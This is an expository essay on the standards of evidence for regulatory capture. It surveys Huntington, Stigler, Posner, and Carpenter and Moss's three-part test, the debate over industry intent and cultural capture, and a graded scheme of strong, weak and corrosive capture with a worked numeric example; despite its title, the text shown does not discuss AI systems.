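# Standards of evidence for regulatory capture, and what they would require of a claim that an AI system shaped its overseers

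## What regulatory capture means and why claims of it are hard to test

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition is slightly shortened from Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In ordinary political talk, people also apply the term to any agency that seems too friendly with companies, and to almost any disaster in a regulated industry. Much of the academic debate is about how few of these claims anyone has shown to be true.

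### Agencies and the firms they regulate

A regulatory agency is a public body that does detailed work a legislature cannot do itself. The legislature passes a general statute, and the agency writes the specific rules, issues licences, inspects firms and penalises violators. An older article in American Heritage sorts American agencies into two groups. The first controlled prices and markets, and included the Interstate Commerce Commission (railroads, trucks and barges) and the Civil Aeronautics Board (airline routes and fares), neither of which still exists. The second polices how firms behave, and includes the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

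Firms take part in rulemaking, and an agency that shut them out would probably write worse rules. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft rule and invites written comments from anyone before finalising it. Officials also meet company engineers and lawyers, and ask for data that nobody outside the company has. In *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking*, a background note for the OECD, Kaur and May (2025) count this expertise among the benefits of corporate engagement. They add that some conversations have to stay confidential because they concern commercially sensitive figures.

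Lobbying is the organised effort to persuade legislators or officials to adopt, change or drop a policy. The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in an agency and jobs in the industry it regulates. An entry barrier is anything that makes it costly or impossible for a new firm to compete, such as a licence that the agency rarely grants. Rents, in the economist's sense, are earnings above what a firm could make if competitors could enter freely. These earnings make an entry barrier worth lobbying for.

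None of this is improper in itself. Kaur and May describe a continuum from useful contributions to outright manipulation, such as the tobacco industry's campaigns to manufacture doubt about the science of smoking. Most corporate activity falls somewhere in between. Disclosure does not settle whether influence is improper, since a company can lobby openly and still skew a policy in its favor.

### From the railroads to Stigler

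The modern idea of regulatory capture began with a railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 under pressure from farmers and commercial shippers, who had suffered from the railroads' high and discriminatory rates. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC* ("marasmus" is a medical word for wasting away), argued that the commission had come to side with the railroads. Huntington held that an agency survives only while its supporters outweigh its opponents. After the First World War the farmers lost influence and the shippers lost interest, so the commission sought support from the railroads, which had by then accepted regulation. The commission survived with their backing but lost its impartiality.

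Huntington supported this with documents. In 1932 the commission reported that there was practically no demand from shippers for control of trucking charges. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges so that trucks could not undercut them. The commission endorsed the regulation of trucking that year, and Congress enacted it in 1935. In 1950 the president proposed nearly identical reorganisations for several commissions. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the railroad commission by 66 votes to 13. Five days later it let the plans for the trade and power commissions stand. Congress had also declared in 1940 that the commission was to regulate all forms of transport fairly and impartially, which gave Huntington a standard for the public interest that later writers on capture often lacked.

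Three years after Huntington, the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalised the story in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, which gave regulatory commissions a life cycle of four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which they lose their vigour, and an old age of decline. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), the federal judge Richard Posner finds the image misleading. People age without anyone attacking them, but he reads Bernstein as describing agencies that the regulated firms had taken over.

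Huntington and Bernstein both describe an agency that starts out on the public's side and later comes to serve the industry. In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, dropped the first stage of that account. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want any of four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing.

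Stigler explains why industries often seek limits on competition instead of cash subsidies. American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. The refiners could have asked for money instead, but they would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that went into refining. Import quotas did not have this drawback. Stigler therefore hypothesizes that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

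Stigler argued that voters put up with this because a small group of producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than a very large group of consumers who each lose a little, an idea ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. That explanation has held up better than his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a chapter on the article and its influence, point out that industries often fight costly regulation and fail to stop it, and that within a few years of the article's publication in 1971, Congress and the agencies were removing the entry barriers Stigler had treated as typical. They also note that the article, though widely cited for regulatory capture, never uses the phrase.

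Posner keeps "capture" for cases in which firms subvert an agency, having "made war on the regulatory agency and won the war". He excludes statutes that the legislature intended as a favour to an industry, since nobody had to defeat the agency that carries them out. On that usage, several of Stigler's best examples are not capture. Carpenter and Moss count both kinds, because an industry can turn a law to its advantage when it is written as well as when it is enforced.

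The worry that private interests corrupt government is much older than any of these writers. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, finds that earlier generations of American reformers understood the problem, though they did not call it "capture". Posner cites a remark by Woodrow Wilson from 1911, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Capture, Ancient and Modern* goes back to Aristotle, for whom the tyrant reduces the common good to his own self-interest. According to the editors' summary of Novak's history in *Failures of Capture Scholarship* (2014), reformers created administrative agencies in large part to get around undue influence in legislatures. If so, abolishing a captured agency may only return the problem to the legislature.

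### Two disasters and a book

By the 1970s the theory of capture had also become a political force. According to Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the 2014 volume, the theory gave Ted Kennedy and Jimmy Carter common ground with Ronald Reagan and helped end entry controls on airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls.

Claims of regulatory capture returned with the financial crisis of 2007–2009, from both the left and the right. The Chicago economist Gary Becker blamed the capture of regulators by the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Simon Johnson and James Kwak's *13 Bankers* described American officials as more or less the puppets of a Wall Street oligarchy. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico, the conservative columnist Gerald O'Driscoll wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*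 that the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had been a rubber stamp for BP. A year later, the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate that regulatory capture was not getting the attention it deserved.

Congress was meanwhile writing new financial rules and setting up new bodies to enforce them. According to the Tobin Project, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, its scholars were advising policymakers on these reforms in 2009 and 2010 and kept hearing the question of how to protect the new agencies from capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* was their attempt to answer it. Whitehouse and James Leach, a former Republican congressman, wrote the afterword, and in 2016 the book inspired a public forum with Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren, senators from opposing parties.

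Carpenter and Moss noticed that the dozens of capture claims made after the financial crisis fitted the news but came with hardly any solid evidence. Staff had moved back and forth between Wall Street and the agencies that missed the bad loans. A telecommunications commissioner had cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. Capture is a plausible reading of such facts, but they object that plausibility "lies quite a distance from proof". If neighbours hear a father and son quarrel bitterly days before someone murders the father, the police have good reason to investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

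Scholars have had disputes of this kind too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public clamour for supervision, that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission did. Huntington, who admired Olney's foresight, dated the commission's turn towards the railroads to the end of the First World War, about 25 years after the letter.

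Better evidence is hard to get, and carelessness is only part of the reason. To show that lobbying changed a rule, an investigator needs to estimate what the agency would have written without it. Kaur and May note that this counterfactual is usually impossible to observe. Elections, budgets and honest disagreement also change policy, often in the direction lobbyists want. The investigator also has to say what the public interest required, which is often what the parties dispute. Carpenter and Moss responded with a three-part test that requires anyone claiming capture to address each of these points explicitly.

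Wallach suspects that the vagueness of "capture" is a large part of its appeal. Anyone who calls an agency captured doesn't have to explain why its policy is bad, and can dismiss whoever defends the policy as a tool of the industry. Wallach applies this criticism to the 2014 volume too, reading it as an effort to justify stricter regulation in the way the older theory justified deregulation. That may be unfair to the introduction, where the editors ask for more evidence from everyone, but it fits some of the later chapters better.

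### Influence, corruption and failure

Carpenter and Moss complain that writers often equate capture with influence, corruption or regulatory failure. Each of these can occur without capture.

Influence is a broader term than capture. If a manufacturer shows that a draft safety rule specifies a test no laboratory can perform, and the agency corrects the rule, the manufacturer has influenced regulation and the public is better off. Kaur and May point out that even hard-nosed lobbying can happen to serve the public. Influence becomes capture when it repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest, and a count of meetings or accepted comments cannot establish that by itself.

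Corruption, in the modern sense of bribes and illicit favours, concerns an official's conduct, and an inspector can take a gift without changing anything in return. Capture can happen without bribes. Huntington described an exchange of political support involving commissioners with an enviable reputation for honesty. The drilling regulator blamed for the Gulf spill had proven cases of bribery, but whether the industry had captured the agency's policy is a separate and disputed question.

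Regulatory failure is the easiest thing to mistake for capture, because a disaster makes it visible. In the column, O'Driscoll wrote "Obviously, regulation failed" and diagnosed capture within a couple of sentences. But an agency can also fail because it has too few inspectors or a weak statute, or because its staff misjudged a risk that the industry misjudged too. Capture can also last for decades without a disaster to draw attention to it. If Stigler was right about the Civil Aeronautics Board, the harm was that new airlines never got started.

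Some official definitions of capture leave out the industry's intent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines capture as a regulator acting in the interest of the regulated industry rather than the public. An agency that drifted toward the industry without anyone pushing it would count as captured under this definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's. OECD (2017) uses a phrase very close to theirs but also omits intent.

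The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. An agency short of inspectors needs more money and an official who takes bribes should be prosecuted, but claims of capture have tended to lead to more drastic proposals. Huntington wanted Congress to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission as an independent body and divide its regulatory work among three new commissions inside the Department of Commerce. Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners whose political support came from the carriers. Carpenter and Moss object that casual claims of capture too often come with a demand to abandon the agency when reform might be enough.

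Wallach has a fair answer to them from the 1970s, when a theory with thin evidence led to cheaper trucking and affordable air travel. But the trucking and airline regulators were accused of keeping competitors out, so removing their rules took away what the industry was supposed to have gained. The bank supervisors and the drilling regulator were accused of being too lenient. Abolishing a lenient regulator without replacing it would give the industry more of the leniency it was accused of seeking.

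## The three-part test for capture and the dispute over intent

Carpenter and Moss derive their test from their definition, so the test is only as strict as the definition's wording. They call capture a "result or process", which covers both an agency that already serves an industry and the events that brought it there. The phrase "in law or application" covers statutes too, because once an industry has tilted a law in its favour, other groups will find it very hard to make the agency administer it for the public. "Consistently or repeatedly" excludes isolated favours, so a single undeserved exemption isn't capture by itself, though it is a bad decision and may involve a corrupt official.

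The remaining clauses require that regulation shift from serving the public to serving the regulated firms, and that this happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The shift must be away from the public interest as well as toward the industry's, because the two often coincide. Airlines and passengers, for example, both want safe planes. "Industry" is partly shorthand, since Carpenter and Moss accept that a labour union or a group of activists could also capture a regulator, for example by obtaining stricter safety rules than the public would want. The definition does not specify a method, so bribes, campaign money, threats of retaliation and friendly persuasion can all lead to capture if the other conditions hold.

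### The three showings

Anyone who claims capture, on this view, ought to do three things:

- provide a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account specific enough for somebody else to show that it is wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and intended, to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

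Carpenter and Moss call proof of all three the "gold standard" for a diagnosis of capture.

The 1940 law that required the Interstate Commerce Commission to treat all forms of transport fairly and impartially would be an adequate standard for the first showing. A critic could compare the commission's rulings on railroads and trucks against it, and might find that the commission had complied. Defining the public interest as whatever an independent agency would have decided would be inadequate, because anyone using that definition could treat each decision they disliked as proof that the agency was not independent.

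The second showing, that policy shifted, needs a benchmark. If inspectors stop issuing fines while violations continue at the old rate, the benchmark is their earlier record of fines. If an industry obtained a favourable law from the start, there is no better past policy to compare it with, so the investigator has to measure the law against the model of the public interest. Showing that a policy suits an industry, or that nobody in the industry objects to it, does not establish a shift. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and he presumed that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, because the American system makes any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

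For the third showing, an investigator might produce a company's plan to weaken a rule, records of its lobbyists pressing for the change, and a final text that follows their draft. A list of officials who later joined the company would not be enough. Although Carpenter and Moss insist on proof, their causal standard is lenient. They ask only that the industry's efforts "plausibly" caused part of the shift, on the grounds that nobody can run a randomised experiment on the writing of a statute. The test is therefore strict mainly in requiring evidence of what the industry did and meant to do.

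### Yardsticks for the public interest

Carpenter and Moss do not define the public interest, but they mention two ways of measuring it. The first is to look at the repeated choices of democratic majorities or their elected representatives. They stress repetition because a majority can act on a passing impulse, a danger James Madison described in the *Federalist Papers*. The second is welfare economics, which adds up a policy's gains and losses for everyone it affects. A third measure, the purpose of the statute, appears in their discussion of agencies that regulate less strictly than the legislature intended. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, quotes a version of this measure from the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, who looks for persistent influence out of proportion to the balance of interests originally envisaged for the regulatory system. Shapiro adds that it is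 hard to determine what balance Congress intended.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, argued that Citibank's credit card late fees broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classified late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business because of the state's favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for Citibank, although it acknowledged that the agency seemed to have acted because of the litigation.

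The agency does fairly well when judged by statutory purpose, since the Supreme Court accepted its reading of the law. It does less well when judged by the wishes of democratic majorities, since Californians had elected the legislature whose law the rule displaced, and 25 states supported Smiley in the Supreme Court against 15 for Citibank. But members of Congress are elected too, so anyone using this standard has to say whose majority counts. The result under welfare economics is unclear. A bank that can charge late payers directly need not raise interest rates for everyone, and a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Critics answer that some card companies make their money by keeping people in debt and collecting fees from them.

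The Federal Reserve's treatment of mortgage lenders shows nearly the opposite pattern. In 1994 Congress passed a law to protect home buyers from certain kinds of loan, whichever institution made them. The Federal Reserve nonetheless declined to conduct consumer-protection examinations of nonbank lenders. This decision seems to Kwak to contradict the law. But its defenders at the time could have made a respectable economic argument that light regulation would make credit cheaper and easier to get.

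Anyone who can choose the standard for the public interest after seeing a decision can make almost any agency look captured or not captured. Engstrom warns in *Corralling Capture* that "virtually any policy can be framed in public interest terms". To limit this freedom, Carpenter and Moss ask for a defeasible model of the public interest, which must not be true by definition and which its author must defend openly enough that others can argue against it. They do not expect everyone to agree, because claims about the common good involve values as well as facts. Coglianese (2016) argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that the term is hard to pin down for similar reasons, since what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values, and what they assume would otherwise have happened.

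A fair model also has to rely on what people could have known when the agency decided. Kwak points out that a sensible gamble can still lose, so a terrible outcome such as the financial crisis does not by itself prove that relaxing the rules on banks was wrong. Kwak doubts that the crisis was a fluke, but does not think one can label all the deregulation before it contrary to the public interest.

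Carpenter suggested two firmer starting points in an essay for ProMarket (2021). Economists largely agree on the benefits of free trade, which gives a reason to suspect regulations that restrict commerce. Abundant evidence that tobacco damages health supports a public interest in regulating it. Both cases are unusually easy, and neither would help much with credit card fees. Majorities are also an awkward guide in some fields. Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024), writing about environmental regulation in New Zealand, argue that people underestimate how much they depend on healthy ecosystems, and that much of the cost of neglect will fall on future generations, who cannot vote.

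### Why motive and benefit are not enough

People who claim capture often offer a motive in place of the third part of the test, because it is hard to document what firms did behind the scenes. Carpenter and Moss warn against this by quoting a character in a P. D. James novel, who says, "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Nearly every regulated firm would like lower costs or fewer competitors, so a motive cannot distinguish captured agencies from the rest.

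Benefit is a poor substitute too. Stigler told researchers to infer a regulation's true purpose by looking at who gained and who lost from it. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that regulation always moves income around, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the southern states. They concluded that larger rivals were using regulation as a "predatory device". Carpenter and Moss think this conclusion goes far beyond the statistics. A firm can gain from a rule by coincidence, through an agency's mistake, or as a side effect of a policy that serves the public.

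American drug regulation is a good counterexample to Stigler's method. Carpenter notes in the ProMarket essay that the established companies with the most to gain from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought hard against both. Anyone who looked only at who benefited would have wrongly concluded that these companies had procured the laws. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues more generally that when an agency's decisions match an industry's wishes, the cause may be ordinary political representation, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

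A test that requires evidence of intent will miss some real cases of capture. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they believe that people diagnose capture far too often. Their best example shows how strict the requirement is. In a footnote, they suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airline for decades, comes closest in the United States to meeting the gold standard. Many critics had argued that the board's rules did not serve the public. At a Senate hearing in February 1975, Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official in the Justice Department, testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they regulated, and that the board was no exception.

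Carpenter and Moss still conclude that proof of the airlines' action and intent "remains elusive". Baker was urging Congress to change the statute, and spoke mainly about how agencies generally behave. Like Olney's letter about the railroads, his testimony was one man's opinion, and it did not describe what any company had done to bring about capture.

The airline regulator may still have been captured, because the test only separates proven capture from unproven capture. Most of the agencies in the unproven group may be there because nobody kept or released the right documents. Carpenter and Moss allow for partial findings. A researcher who lacks one of the three components should be careful about "what exactly has been established", but can still report a harmful shift in policy without claiming to know who caused it.

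### Capture that nobody planned

The case for relaxing the intent requirement comes largely from Kwak's work on cultural capture. Kwak argues that regulators can end up serving an industry without greed or dishonesty, because they identify with the people they regulate, look up to them, or have friends among them. For example, an official might meet an investment bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and has children in the same class as the official's. None of this is evidence of whether the bank's proposal is any good, but it may well affect how much the official trusts the lawyer's account of it. The effect should be strongest on technical questions where the evidence is disputed, because the official has less reliable evidence to judge by.

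Kwak supports the argument with experiments from psychology and economics. In one, Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random. Such experiments show that irrelevant status can change how people treat each other, but not that it changed any banking rule. Kwak concedes that researchers probably cannot isolate such motives in real regulatory decisions.

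The evidence from inside financial regulation is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. One of its executives, who had flown in from another office, greeted a stranger he took for one of the visitors. The stranger, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The story is good evidence of how that official felt, but not of how the feeling affected any decision the official made.

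Companies can cultivate such feelings on purpose, but often they don't need to. An employee of the offshore drilling regulator in Louisiana said that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies, and that some were lifelong friends of the people they inspected, having grown up in the same towns.

Carpenter and Moss include cultural capture in their definition, provided it meets the same standard as every other kind. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit, though the regulator need not realise what is happening. An industry that spent ten years funding seminars to win bank examiners over to its view might qualify, while a shared education would not. Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the same volume, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, is less strictly worded. It describes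 cultural capture as a regulator's sincere belief that helping the industry is the best way to serve the public, and does not repeat that the industry must have set out to create the belief.

Kwak accepts that cultural capture is not always capture in the editors' sense. He also thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it decided the outcome. In Kwak (2013), *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, he recalled that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Some of the officials who relaxed the rules on banks had believed in free markets long before they took office, and presidents had appointed them for that belief. But Kwak doesn't think an influence should be ignored just because it is hard to test, since a government that guards only against bribes and lucrative job offers leaves other routes of influence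 open.

Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, go further and drop industry intent from the test. They still require that industry influence moved decisions away from the public interest, but they look for the evidence inside the agency. Their study of how the British drug regulator handled the painkiller Vioxx breaks cultural capture into three steps that a researcher can check: officials share the industry's way of seeing a problem and so stop questioning its claims, they dismiss or sideline people and information critical of the industry, and they then base the decision on the industry's positions and data. Minutes and correspondence may show whether officials heard the critics and how they answered them, even if the company's files stay closed.

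Dropping the intent requirement has a real advantage. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, it is much harder to prove a case against a company that keeps its plans out of writing than against one that records them, although the public may suffer equally from both. A test without intent would also cover cases like the Louisiana inspectors, where there may never have been a plan. The remedies would differ as well. Restrictions on lobbying make sense against a campaign, but an agency whose staff all come from the same background might do better to recruit more widely or, as Kwak suggests, to appoint an internal devil's advocate.

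The disadvantage is that capture becomes harder to tell apart from losing an argument. Engstrom complains that capture without material incentives starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which "some ideas win out; some do not". Heims and Moxon's steps help distinguish the two, since officials who weigh the critics' evidence and reject it behave differently from officials who never look at it. The steps do not fully solve Kwak's problem with ideology, because an official who believed in free markets before meeting any bankers might dismiss the same critics for the same reasons.

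The test should keep its intent requirement when the accusation is against the industry, because a company should not be blamed for friendships it did nothing to create. Intent matters much less when the question is whether the agency is doing its job. A researcher asking that question could establish the first two parts of the test, trace the influence through the agency's records, and state that the industry's intent is unknown.

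### Lower bars, and a proposal to drop the word

Shapiro responds to the shortage of proof by shifting the burden of proof. He separates two meanings of capture that people often treat as one. In the descriptive sense, an agency is captured when regulated firms have substantial influence over its policies. In the normative sense, it has also failed to serve the public as Congress intended. Normative capture is hard to prove when people disagree about the right policy, so Shapiro proposes that if an agency consistently adopts the policies regulated firms favour, observers should presume capture until the agency or the firms show otherwise.

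Shapiro bases this presumption on the wording of American protective statutes, many of which require an agency to protect people as far as it reasonably can. The workplace-safety law, for instance, aims to give every worker safe conditions "so far as possible". Shapiro says it is safe to assume that regulated firms want the least stringent rules available. An agency that keeps choosing those rules is probably not protecting people as far as possible. It can rebut the presumption by showing that its policies were the best it could do under its mandate.

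The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the best access to the records, and it doesn't require anyone to find a company's secret plans. It works less well where the statute has more than one aim. Shapiro notes that the offshore drilling regulator had to promote oil production as well as keep it safe, so a decision that pleased the oil companies might have followed from its duty to promote production. The assumption about what firms want can also be wrong. According to Wallach, Philip Morris lobbied aggressively in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, and it is easy to suspect that the company hoped to hinder new competitors. The problem of defining the public interest also remains, because deciding whether an agency has rebutted the presumption requires some view of what good policy would have been.

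Doole and colleagues want agencies to treat capture as a risk and manage it before anyone has proved that it happened. An agency might, for example, monitor staff who move to and from the industry and list capture in its risk register. Doole and colleagues define capture broadly, so that it covers any process or customary practice that gives vested interests too much sway over regulation, from the setting of the political agenda to enforcement. To diagnose a case, they require three things: a motive to secure private or sectoral benefit, conditions that allowed the influence, and harm to the public interest. An official who moonlights as a consultant to the firms he regulates has made a bad choice, but the conditions that allowed it include an agency that was unlikely to catch him or punish him much.

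This is a sensible guide to prevention but a much weaker standard of evidence. Doole and colleagues say that mild capture is probably always present, because agencies need to understand the views of the firms they regulate. A diagnosis that fits every agency can't distinguish one from another. They are also undecided about intent. Their criteria require a self-interested motive, yet they write that conditions can drive capture without anyone involved consciously intending it. Carpenter had earlier hoped for a more exact standard. In another essay for ProMarket, he suggested a widely accepted capture "index" for checking agency decisions, but acknowledged that the metrics did not exist and that there were too few qualified auditors to apply them without bias.

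Posner wonders, in a passage that Wallach quotes, whether the term capture "should be retired" for the sake of clarity. He argues that the early writers on capture studied agencies that one could reasonably describe as running a cartel for their industry. Since the 1970s, agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency have regulated pollution or product safety across many industries, and most arguments about them concern how strict they should be. Moss and Carpenter agree that regulation has changed in this way, but prefer a broader definition of capture that still covers the newer kind of regulation.

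In 2021 Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that "capture" had come to suggest so many models and mechanisms that it had lost much of its meaning, and that critics too often applied it to policies that merely disappointed them. If people keep using the word, he wants them to follow "rigid empirical criteria". Dropping it would take away an easy insult, but an investigator who wrote "undue influence" instead would still have to say what made the influence undue and what it changed.

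### How the 2014 volume applies its own test

Wallach's main complaint about *Preventing Regulatory Capture* is that several of its contributors do not follow the standard in its introduction. One of them, Susan Webb Yackee, studied rules that the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where an industry participated heavily, consistently influenced the result, and seemed to work against other political actors. Wallach objects that she gives no account of the public interest, so she cannot distinguish capture from cases where a business won the argument on its merits.

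Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar treats the Food and Drug Administration's 1990s attempt to regulate tobacco as plainly in the public interest, and attributes the opposition to capture by the industry. Wallach replies that every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the move, and that the statute seemed to require the agency to ban any drug it could not find safe, which would have meant taking cigarettes off the market. Wallach also criticises a third chapter, in which Luigi Zingales argues that business interests have captured academic economists. At one point Zingales suggests that economists who consider political feasibility when giving policy advice have in effect given in to lobbyists.

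The objection seems right about Yackee and Cuéllar, at least on Wallach's account of their chapters. Both needed a model of the public interest that a reader could dispute. Cuéllar could have based one on the evidence on smoking and health, but he would still have had to explain why someone who read the statute differently must have been serving the tobacco companies. The objection is weaker against Zingales, because economists do not regulate anyone and the closing chapter presents capturing them as an indirect way to influence the agencies that rely on them. The editors had also said that contributors would need to amend the definition to apply it. Even so, an amendment that drops the first showing loses most of what made the definition an improvement.

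Other chapters examine the evidence closely and mostly use it to cast doubt on famous accusations. Wallach attributes the contrast to politics, but the structure of the test may explain some of it. A claim of capture requires all three showings, so a sceptic can defeat it by undermining any one of them. Careful scholars will therefore find it much easier to publish a refutation than a proof.

The same imbalance weakens one of the volume's broader conclusions. Moss and Carpenter report that credible evidence of severe or pervasive capture is hard to find, and suspect such cases are quite rare. They may be right, but the small number of proven cases is weak evidence for this, because they designed a test that they expected to miss real cases, and it could not fully establish capture even at the Civil Aeronautics Board.

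## Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss suspect that severe capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, is rare. But an industry can take a great deal from the public without capture being that severe, so they grade capture by the harm it does. They also classify it by direction, because some firms want more regulation to keep competitors out, while others want less to save money.

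Capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped, or with the policy and the agency completely replaced. Capture is weak if it reduces the net benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. In entry-barrier capture, the kind that worried Huntington and Stigler, an industry obtains regulation that keeps out competitors. Corrosive capture makes regulation less strict, or cheaper for firms, than the statute intended or the public interest requires.

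Either grade can go with either direction. Here is a candidate for each combination, though nobody has proved any of them to the standard of the three-part test:

- Strong entry-barrier capture: the Civil Aeronautics Board, if its refusal to admit new trunk airlines cost passengers more than its other work was worth to them.
- Weak entry-barrier capture: federal tobacco regulation, if Philip Morris sought it to hinder new competitors but the rules still improve public health.
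- Strong corrosive capture: the Minerals Management Service, if the oil industry had made its safety regulation worse than useless. The Interior Department replaced the agency after the Gulf spill.
- Weak corrosive capture: American drug approval, if industry funding has made reviews too lenient but they still keep many useless or dangerous drugs off the market.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than capture that creates entry barriers. One reason may be that lighter rules cut costs for a whole industry, while an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, so companies can more easily agree to ask for lighter rules. Wallach objects that the older theorists would not have called a failure to regulate capture. That is true, but a company that gets an inspector to ignore violations has made regulation serve its own interests, just as a company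 that uses regulation to keep out a rival has.

Carpenter and Moss think, however, that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected legislators carry it out than when an agency does it alone. Voters can remove the legislators, and may have elected them to deregulate.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator free of undue influence would write a factory-safety rule with a net public benefit of $100 million a year. With no rule, the net benefit is zero. The companies lobby, and the regulator writes a different rule. It might still prevent many accidents and have a net benefit of $40 million a year, or be so distorted that its net benefit is -$20 million. The regulator might also write a toothless rule that makes every factory file a report no inspector reads. That rule has benefits of $5 million a year, because a few managers fix hazards while filling in the form, but the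 paperwork and the agency's staff cost $15 million.

| Rule | Net benefit | Change from repeal | Change from replacement with the uncaptured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaptured | 100 | -100 | 0 |
| Weakly captured | 40 | -40 | +60 |
| Strongly captured | -20 | +20 | +120 |
| Toothless (also strongly captured) | -10 | +10 | +110 |

The toothless rule counts as strongly captured because the public would be better off without it. But repealing it would gain the public only 10, while replacing it would gain 110 before transition costs. Carpenter and Moss make the same point without numbers in a footnote. They say that where strong capture is corrosive, the answer may be to start again with a regulator that imposes the necessary limits on firms.

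An investigator finds capture by comparing the actual rule with the one an uncaptured regulator would have written, and grades it by comparing the actual rule with no rule. A net benefit of 40 over no rule shows that the rule is worth keeping, but not whether an uncaptured rule would have produced 100. A net benefit of -20 doesn't show capture either, because an honest regulator can write a bad rule.

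"Weak" is slightly misleading for the loss of 60 out of 100. Weak capture of a major safety programme can easily harm the public more than strong capture of a minor licensing board. Corrosion alone also has a fairly hard time making a rule worse than no rule, since a rule that does less usually costs less. Some cost or harm has to remain after the weakening, such as the salaries and paperwork in the example, or the public's false belief that somebody is checking the factories.

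### Where the definitions overlap

The rule worth 40 seems to meet the definitions of both weak and strong capture. It is better than no regulation, so the capture is weak. But completely replacing it with the rule worth 100 would serve the public better, and that is one of the two conditions for strong capture.

Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter has a formula that shows where the trouble lies. Let *B* be the benefits of the uncaptured regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the amount that capture takes away. Capture is strong when

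*B* − *K* − *C* < η,

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a cutoff for choosing between the regulation and "something else". In the example *B* − *K* is 100. If the alternative is no regulation, η is 0, and capture is strong once it takes away more than 100. The rule worth 40 has lost 60, so it is weakly captured. But suppose the alternative is a new agency whose rule would be worth 70 after the costs of setting it up. With η at 70, capture is strong once it takes away more than 30, and the same rule is now strongly captured.

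A grade of capture isn't much use if it changes whenever someone thinks of a better replacement for the regulation. Keeping η at 0 and treating replacement as a separate question about remedies is clearer. Strong capture then means regulation that harms the public on balance, which is mostly how the closing chapter uses the term.

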